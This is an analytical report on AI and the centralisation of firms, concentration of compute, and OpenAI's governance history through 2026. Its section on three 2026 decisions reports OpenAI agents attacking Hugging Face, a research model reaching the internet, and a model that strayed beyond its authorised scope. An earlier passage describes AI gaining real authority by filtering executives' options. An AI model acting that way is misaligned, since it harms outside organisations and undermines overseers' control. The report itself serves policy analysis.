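In one of the paper's examples, from the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, its co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

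Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add figures on ownership and market share in the United States:

- "Add-on" deals, in which an investment firm buys a business to merge into one it already owns, rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.
- Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.
- The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

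Mrs. Fields and Walmart used computers to take decisions away from shop managers long before modern AI. The other figures are much weaker evidence. Cheap credit can explain buyouts, and Walmart's low prices can explain the decline of small shops. A large retailer might also leave its managers free to choose their stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which companies that spent more on information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff, but the studies don't show who made the decisions.

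Factory data come closer to testing the model. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* examined more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015, when many began using data to forecast things like demand. Headquarters generally decided which data to collect, and plants where it did so had less authority to make their own decisions, as the model predicts. However, companies that already preferred central control may have been keener to buy forecasting software.

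An older study, *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, looked at who within companies bought computer equipment. Companies that gained more from coordinating their sites were more centralised, which supports the role of λ. But most companies were only partly centralised, whereas in the model headquarters owns either everything or nothing.

Newer surveys cover today's AI but mostly measure who uses it. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. By the end, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with a little over 20% of staff who managed nobody. Leaders might be using it to supervise more closely, or only to write emails. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used it for an average of 1.5 hours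 a week. That seems too little for headquarters to be absorbing a whole company's knowledge, although automated systems could do so without executives using AI themselves.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was spreading from the bottom up as well as from the top down, with some workers using it in firms that hadn't adopted it. About 66% of firms used it to augment tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. So far, the typical firm is closer to Goldfarb's picture than to Mrs. Fields. But workers who use AI don't necessarily have more say in decisions, since a cashier who uses a chatbot may just be following its instructions.

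The decline of middle managers is limited evidence that AI is centralising companies. Quartz reports that American job adverts for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022. But the fall began seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of it. Removing a layer of managers can also give the people below them more freedom. Fortune (2026) describes AI-led flattening as still "far from mainstream".

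There is still little direct evidence on who decides. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI at work, found only nine pieces of such evidence. It also describes a model in which a company refuses to let a better AI decide because employees would then stop developing their judgement. As in the café model, effort matters, but here it gives the company a reason to keep people in charge.

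### Honest data and an honest headquarters

In the café model, information reaches headquarters complete and true, but Soviet managers hid what their factories could produce because a good year brought a higher target. Till records are harder to fake than written reports, so AI might reduce this problem. Managers who know what the system measures can still work towards the measure, for instance by pushing customers to buy this week instead of next.

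The model's headquarters bargains for a larger share of the income but doesn't lie, play favourites or give up profit for the sake of control. Stalin's government handed out trucks as political favours, and a higher K would not have changed its reasons for doing so. In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi warn that a planning system, or the people who call for one, might serve interests other than the public's.

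Headquarters could also lose control to its own software. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. If an AI system chooses which options the executives see, it can gain real authority even though they still sign the decisions. In the café model, this would still count as control by headquarters.

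### From ownership to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation in three ways. Large companies have more money and more reason to lobby. The companies that own AI systems may also control what people read, because the same systems search for and summarise the news. If AI makes knowledge less valuable to the person who has it, people may also spend less on education, and education tends to support democracy. They say the outcome depends on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account, and they mention remedies such as citizens' assemblies and social wealth funds without endorsing any.

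Brynjolfsson had made the underlying point before, in *The Turing Trap* (2022). People kept some power as long as useful knowledge stayed in their heads, because nobody else could buy it there. Once knowledge is digital, a company can own it. He has since been more explicit about the danger, calling the risk of extreme economic and political concentration "very real" in an email to a newspaper columnist, quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026).

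In the café model, a change that raises total earnings may still leave the managers worse off. Suppose each of two cafés earns 30 alone or 100 with help from headquarters, and all three parties earn 400 together. If the managers own the cafés, the Shapley value gives each of them about 132 and headquarters about 137. Now suppose central ownership raises the total to 440, and headquarters can earn 220 with only one manager and nothing without either. The Shapley value then gives each manager 110 and headquarters 220.

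In the model, the parties choose the arrangement together, so headquarters would have to pay the managers to agree to the change. A real company might not have to pay them if it already owns the cafés and can record its managers at work, because it may be able to copy what they know without their consent.

The managers still get 110 each because headquarters can't earn anything without them. If AI let headquarters run both cafés just as well on its own, the same formula would give it all 440, and a strike by the managers would cost it nothing.

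## Who has the computing power for AI research

In the café model, headquarters already has its AI, but somebody has to train a real system first. The critics argue that so few organisations can afford this that those few end up with both the resources and the choice of what to research. The figures support the claim about resources, but it is less clear that companies have narrowed what researchers study.

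### Industry's share of research

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known measurements in *Science* in 2023. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice of the article from their institute, MIT IDE, lists computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers as the ingredients that industry increasingly dominates. The article also tracks results.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
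|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the largest models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| How often industry, alone or with a university, had the best model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Ahmed and his co-authors used a model's number of parameters as a rough stand-in for compute. In image recognition, the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times larger than the average academic one. In Canada, academics' demand for GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use, had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the national computing service could meet only 20% of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

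The article's comparison of budgets is less convincing, because the $340 billion it gives for industry spending on AI covers the whole world and probably includes a lot besides research, while the $1.5 billion it gives for government spending covers only American non-defence agencies. The conference figures also show that most papers in 2020 had no industry author. Companies dominated the largest models much more than they did research in general.

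Companies still make most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 from 2025, of which companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were responsible for 42. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its staff pick models that are state of the art, historically significant or highly cited, so the list would rarely include a hospital's program for reading scans.

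Outsiders also find it harder to check what companies have done. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the year's 95 notable models.

### Have research topics narrowed?

Even if a few companies owned most of the chips, researchers elsewhere could still pursue many other ideas. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for signs that this variety was disappearing in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They feared that everyone would invest in deep learning, which trains networks of artificial neurons on large datasets, and then find it hard to switch if its weaknesses became serious. Carmakers had become similarly committed to the petrol engine.

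They collected 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, and picked out those about AI. Software then grouped words that tended to appear together into about 560 topics. One of their three measures of diversity, the Rao-Stirling index, takes every pair of topics and adds up

share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them

Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose half of all papers are about language and half are about images, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2. The index is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the second half were about symbolic logic instead, at a distance of 0.9 from language, the index would be 0.225. A field therefore has a high index only if its papers are divided between topics that are far apart.

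Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, both on this index and on a simpler measure of how evenly papers are spread. It fell in some of the checks that used other methods. "Stagnation" describes this better than the title's "narrowing".

Klinger and his co-authors also drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote more about advertising, recommendations and making GPUs run faster, while academics wrote more about medical imaging, healthcare, law and ethics. But when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each had published, the difference in diversity was statistically significant on at most three of nine measures. Some of the organisations with the least diverse research were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

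Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for papers without one. The ratio was still about two to one after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. This may mean that companies steer everyone else's research, or only that they hire good researchers. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and can't show cause. They also concede that some variety in research may be a bad sign, if it comes from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

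Their data end two years before ChatGPT's release. Research has since spread across more countries, and Stanford HAI reports that 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024 came from China, up from 33 in 2021. This spread doesn't necessarily widen the range of ideas, since a laboratory in Beijing can study the same techniques as one in California. Citation counts have become a worse guide to companies' influence because they miss research that companies keep secret.

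### Chips, data centres and spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the analyst's newsletter *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested that quarter.

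The same four companies and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. To compare different chips, it uses "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million of these, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China.

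The owners of AI chips are often not their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
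| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6 million, or roughly a third of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies rent much of the rest to other customers, and Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose adverts and posts. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. An unknown part of the total goes on answering customers' questions, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

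The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs it for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. In China, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

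Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year. The world's total AI compute has grown at the same rate since 2022, so the biggest sites don't seem to be taking a larger share of it.

Training runs have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At the lower rate, it increases about a thousandfold in five years.

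### Public computing for universities

Governments have tried to give academics an alternative to industry's computing power. In January 2023, an American task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. At their 2026 rate, the four big companies invest that much in about 31 hours. A smaller pilot began in January 2024 and depended partly on industry contributions. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits.

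Europe has built more of its own computing capacity. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is 1.4% of what OpenAI was using three months later, and AI researchers share the machine with climate scientists and physicists. The European Commission has also proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. If each chip equaled an H100, one gigafactory would have about 6% of OpenAI's 2025 total, though newer chips would be faster. Large training runs also need engineers to repair hardware that keeps failing, and few university groups have them.

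Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want universities to have enough compute to audit commercial models and to build alternatives where there is little profit, though they don't think academics need to match companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built its Olmo 3.1 model on a smaller budget than companies have. Stanford HAI reports that the model has 32 billion parameters, against an estimated 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4, and performs comparably on several tests. The institute achieved this largely by choosing and cleaning its training data carefully.

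"Comparably" is an overstatement, however. In a chart in the same report, Olmo 3 scores 78.1% on a school mathematics competition and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so Olmo 3 made three times as many mistakes. Olmo 3 may be good enough for studying how models work, but probably not for checking what the most capable models can do.

### Why scale pays

Training is expensive, but a finished model can serve any number of customers. If F is the yearly cost of developing a competitive model, c is the cost of serving one customer and q is the number of customers, the average cost per customer is

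F/q + c

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a year on development, and each customer pays $60 a year and costs $40 to serve. With 100 million customers, the company spends $50 per customer and earns a $1 billion profit. With 10 million, it spends $140 per customer and loses $800 million. It needs 50 million customers to break even. If development costs then rise 2.4-fold in a year, as Cottier and colleagues found for the largest training runs, it needs 120 million, so even a company with 100 million customers would have to attract more or raise prices.

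In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expect strong competition among less capable models, which cost much less to develop. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they describe the leading developers as fierce competitors but still think economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

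The cost of serving customers weakens this argument somewhat. It grows with every customer, so a large company doesn't have a lower serving cost per customer. OpenAI's even split between research and serving suggests that serving is a large part of the total. Models that work on a problem for hours before answering also make each use more expensive.

The shortage of chips strengthens the advantage of large buyers. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and three companies make most of the fast memory used with them. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. A company that can place large orders years ahead gets chips that buyers who can't, such as university departments, don't get. Alphabet had purchase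 commitments of $924 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald.

Cloud companies have also invested in the AI developers that rent computing power from them. An early example was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has invested in Anthropic too. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reported in January 2025 that such deals required the developers to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud service.

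If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $7 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor gets most of its cash back as revenue and keeps its shares, though it has to pay to run the servers. The developer gets chips it could hardly have bought otherwise, but becomes dependent on its supplier. The supplier may also be a rival, as Google is to Anthropic.

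Korinek and Vipra worry that a company with power at one level of this chain could extend it to other levels. A cloud company might give its own models the best chips, or a model developer might copy the products of businesses that build on its model. So far, suppliers seem to prefer the income from selling to competitors. SpaceXAI, for example, built the Colossus data centres for its own models and now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

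### Rivalry among a few

By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks, so no company has had a lasting monopoly. New competitors have also arrived quickly. xAI began in 2023 and had one of the world's largest AI data centres the following year, though it had Elon Musk's money.

The price of using AI models has also fallen. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the lowest price for a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge was $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022. By October 2024, it was $0.07. Open-weight models, which are some way behind the best closed ones, help keep prices down.

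The spending might not last either. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. If AI revenue disappoints, some companies will have to cut back, and cheap second-hand computing could help smaller laboratories. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies bought fibre-optic cable for far less than it had cost to lay. But the companies with the most cash would be best placed to buy the computing.

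Computing power can have few owners who still compete strongly with each other. Boeing and Airbus compete for large orders, which benefits airlines, but almost no other company can build a large passenger jet. Similarly, competition between a few AI developers gives customers better and cheaper models, but it doesn't give a new laboratory the money it needs to compete.

Competition can keep the number of companies low. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied industries where companies win customers by spending heavily up front on quality or advertising. When such a market grows, the leaders spend more, which stops many new companies from entering. AI fits this pattern well, because a developer that falls behind has to pay for a larger training run, and so does everyone who wants to keep up with it.

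The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. It is about 2,200 for the compute held by the five developers in the table, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The true figure would be lower because the table leaves out Chinese developers and many smaller ones. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power. A few companies may hold a large share because they are efficient.

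Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* raises a related worry about monopsony, in which sellers face too few buyers. With only a few employers at the frontier, researchers might have to accept lower pay or study whatever those employers want. There is little sign of lower pay. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth over $100 million to leave its rivals. Limits on what researchers can study are more plausible, since someone whose idea needs a million chips can take it to only a handful of companies, all racing towards similar goals.

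Rivalry does protect the public in one important way. A government or a large customer that dislikes one developer's terms can go to another.

### Autonomy or scaling?

Siddarth and colleagues blame the aim of autonomy, but the dominant method of the past decade would have made research expensive anyway. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which found that a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls steadily as its training compute, C, rises:

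L ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 29%. These gains are small and extremely expensive, but they were unusually predictable, and each one tended to improve the model at many tasks at once. A company has the same reason to scale up whether it wants to help translators or replace them.

The aim of building autonomous AI probably matters more to the investors who pay for the computing power. An AI assistant that makes an employee on $60,000 a year 20% more productive is worth roughly $12,000 a year to the employer, while a system that does the whole job could be worth up to $60,000. People around the world earn more than $50 trillion a year from their work, and the chance of capturing even a small part of that makes $700 billion of investment easier to justify. Autonomous systems also use more compute once they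 are running, because they don't have to wait for a person to read each answer.

Scaling is a good explanation for the high cost of frontier research, and the hope of replacing workers helps explain why anyone will fund it. If all the leading laboratories switched to building AI that assists workers, they would probably spend less, but the best models would still be far beyond a university's budget.

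In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that power had become concentrated "almost by accident". This is plausible if he meant that nobody planned it. But the expense of training large models was foreseeable, and Amodei had more warning than most because he and Jared Kaplan were among the co-authors of the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models".

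## OpenAI and who decides in it

Decision-making at OpenAI is better documented than at any other leading AI company, because a lawsuit made its founders' emails public and two state governments negotiated over its structure. Its founders started it partly to stop anyone from gaining sole control of advanced AI.

### The founders' plan

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. OpenAI (2015) promised research free from financial obligations and described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be as widely distributed as possible.

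*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's announcement on the day it came out, with the phrase "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website has since dropped the word "safely". The original wording allowed the founders to hold things back. Within weeks, Sutskever wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

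OpenAI's 2015 announcement called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", which is a good description of augmentation. Its 2018 charter instead defined the goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform people. The charter also said that OpenAI would need "substantial resources" and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but did not explain how much concentration is undue. As the critics' argument predicts, the aim of autonomy came first and the need for money second. But the difference in wording probably exaggerates the change in aims, since the 2015 announcement already discussed human-level AI.

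By 2017, before they wrote the charter, the founders had agreed that a nonprofit probably couldn't raise enough to pay for the computing power they needed, and they discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed to avoid an AI dictatorship, so it shouldn't adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email they asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

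According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, Musk tried again in early 2018, proposing either a majority stake for himself or a merger with his carmaker, Tesla. The other three refused, and he left the board that year. In December he told them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

Musk and OpenAI each had reasons to publicise the emails that suited them, so the published selection may be misleading. But the founders wrote the emails long before the court case. The emails suggest that the founders sincerely wanted to prevent one-person control, and that the cost of computing nearly led them to accept it anyway.

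### Profit with a cap

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit so that it could take investors' money. OpenAI said it needed the money because it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing and staff.

OpenAI capped what investors could earn. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of its directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

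Formally, investors gained a share of the profits and the board members kept their votes. The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but didn't get a seat on the nonprofit's board. However, OpenAI now depended on Microsoft for both money and computers, and this dependence soon mattered to the board.

### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. On the 17th, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

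Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, compare the events after Altman's dismissal to a film. Microsoft offered a job to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

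The four directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but employees and Microsoft, who had no vote, got the decision reversed. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, and OpenAI couldn't develop anything without them. The employees' motives were probably mixed, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal at risk.

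The employees succeeded by using leverage that, according to step 4 of the critics' argument, AI would remove. If OpenAI's systems had been able to do its research in 2023, the directors could have ignored the threat to leave. The employees used their leverage to bring back a chief executive, but employees could also use it to stop one. They may lose it soon. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, cites a prediction by OpenAI that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he says he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

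### The 2025 recapitalisation

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control over OpenAI and receive billions of dollars in shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI argued it had to restructure to raise the money its mission required. Investors were also pressing for the change, and those who put in $6.6 billion that autumn could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

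Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing the nonprofit's control would betray the public the nonprofit was supposed to benefit. Tech Policy Press added that the attorneys general could still supervise the nonprofit afterwards, but that it might no longer have the power to carry out their instructions.

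The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in this case "all of humanity". Only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her.

The attorneys general got OpenAI to change its plan, which is the clearest case in the company's history of elected officials affecting who controls it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025). In a letter to California's attorney general that month, the company defended the rest of the plan, under which the nonprofit would also become a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025).

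The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation started with 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

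OpenAI no longer caps investors' profits, so they can keep gains that would once have gone to the nonprofit. The Foundation has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI's board also lost its sole right to declare that the company had built AGI, a declaration on which Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until a panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

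The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, that lets it choose the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's main powers.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Nine of its 11 members are also company directors |
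| Halting a release for safety reasons | The Foundation's safety committee | Its powers cover only safety and security |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The company, with the Foundation's consent | California must get 21 days' notice |
| Prices, customers and most product decisions | The company's board and managers | They must consider the mission, but also investors' profits |

On paper, the safety committee can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests, and its chair can't be a director of the company. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission.

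The charter's promise about concentration has much weaker protection. OpenAI must publish the charter and use its principles, but no committee is responsible for stopping decisions because they would concentrate power. A decision to cut off a competitor, for instance, might not count as a safety issue.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use even the powers it has. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the Foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The directors' dismissal of Altman is a weak counterexample, because their stated reason was his lack of candour and they were overruled within days.

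*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its main complaint is that only Christiano and the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve on the Foundation's board without also serving on the company's. The other nine directors sit on both boards, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". That concern is understandable after 2023, but a board that never disagrees with the company provides little oversight.

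The critics won some of what they wanted. When OpenAI revised its plan, Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the nonprofit might not be able to fire the company's directors, and the final agreement says that it can. But the agreement also allows the Foundation to give up its Class N shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, raises the opposite concern that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. She wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into this before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

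### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI was too expensive to develop without commercial funding.

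On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk was an awkward defender of those promises, since he owned a competitor and had once wanted control of OpenAI. The attorneys general had achieved more without a trial, because OpenAI needed them not to object.

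### Three decisions in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September another research model found a way onto the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had its own agents look for other ways out, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but none of them had any say in whether the training was safe enough to continue.

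Two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. They may well have told OpenAI earlier, but they didn't announce the findings until late October, about three weeks after training had resumed. The public therefore couldn't use them to judge whether OpenAI was resuming too soon.

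California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he accuses the company of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and of obstructing his inquiries. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta had less leverage when seeking this information in 2026 than he had in 2025, when OpenAI wanted something from him.

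OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it was probably the right decision, and shows that a company under commercial pressure can hold a product back. But American law didn't require a regulator to approve the release, so the public would have had to rely on the same few people if they had decided to release it. The Foundation's safety committee could have stopped the release, but it is part of OpenAI.

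The third decision involved a competitor. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, bought Cursor, and OpenAI then announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. OpenAI understandably wouldn't want to supply a product that Musk owns, but the programmers who relied on its models in Cursor had no part in the decision.

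The main outside check in this case is competition, since those programmers can switch to another developer's model. Competition protects customers less if every developer behaves the same way, and Anthropic had already done something similar. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. Cursor could also complain to a court or a competition regulator, though American courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival.

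### Access and control

OpenAI's best defence is that far more people can use its technology than if it had stayed a small laboratory. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, most of whom don't pay. That is fairly close to the wide distribution the founders promised in 2015.

The company also argues that the Foundation can do more good with a large stake in a successful business. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, says the new structure keeps the nonprofit in charge and gives it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026, with commitments against concentrating AI power in any single organisation, including OpenAI.

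ChatAI replies that the principles are broad enough to allow almost any decision. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) points out that the principles also omit OpenAI's promise in the 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and was close to building AGI first. California's agreement still requires OpenAI to publish the old charter, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. It would have been hard to enforce anyway, since OpenAI would have judged whether the other project qualified.

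People with free ChatGPT accounts benefit from the technology, but wide access doesn't give users a say in which model OpenAI trains next or how much risk it takes with other people's computers. Users can switch to a competitor, but that doesn't help the patients whose health records OpenAI's agents may have reached, as California alleges.

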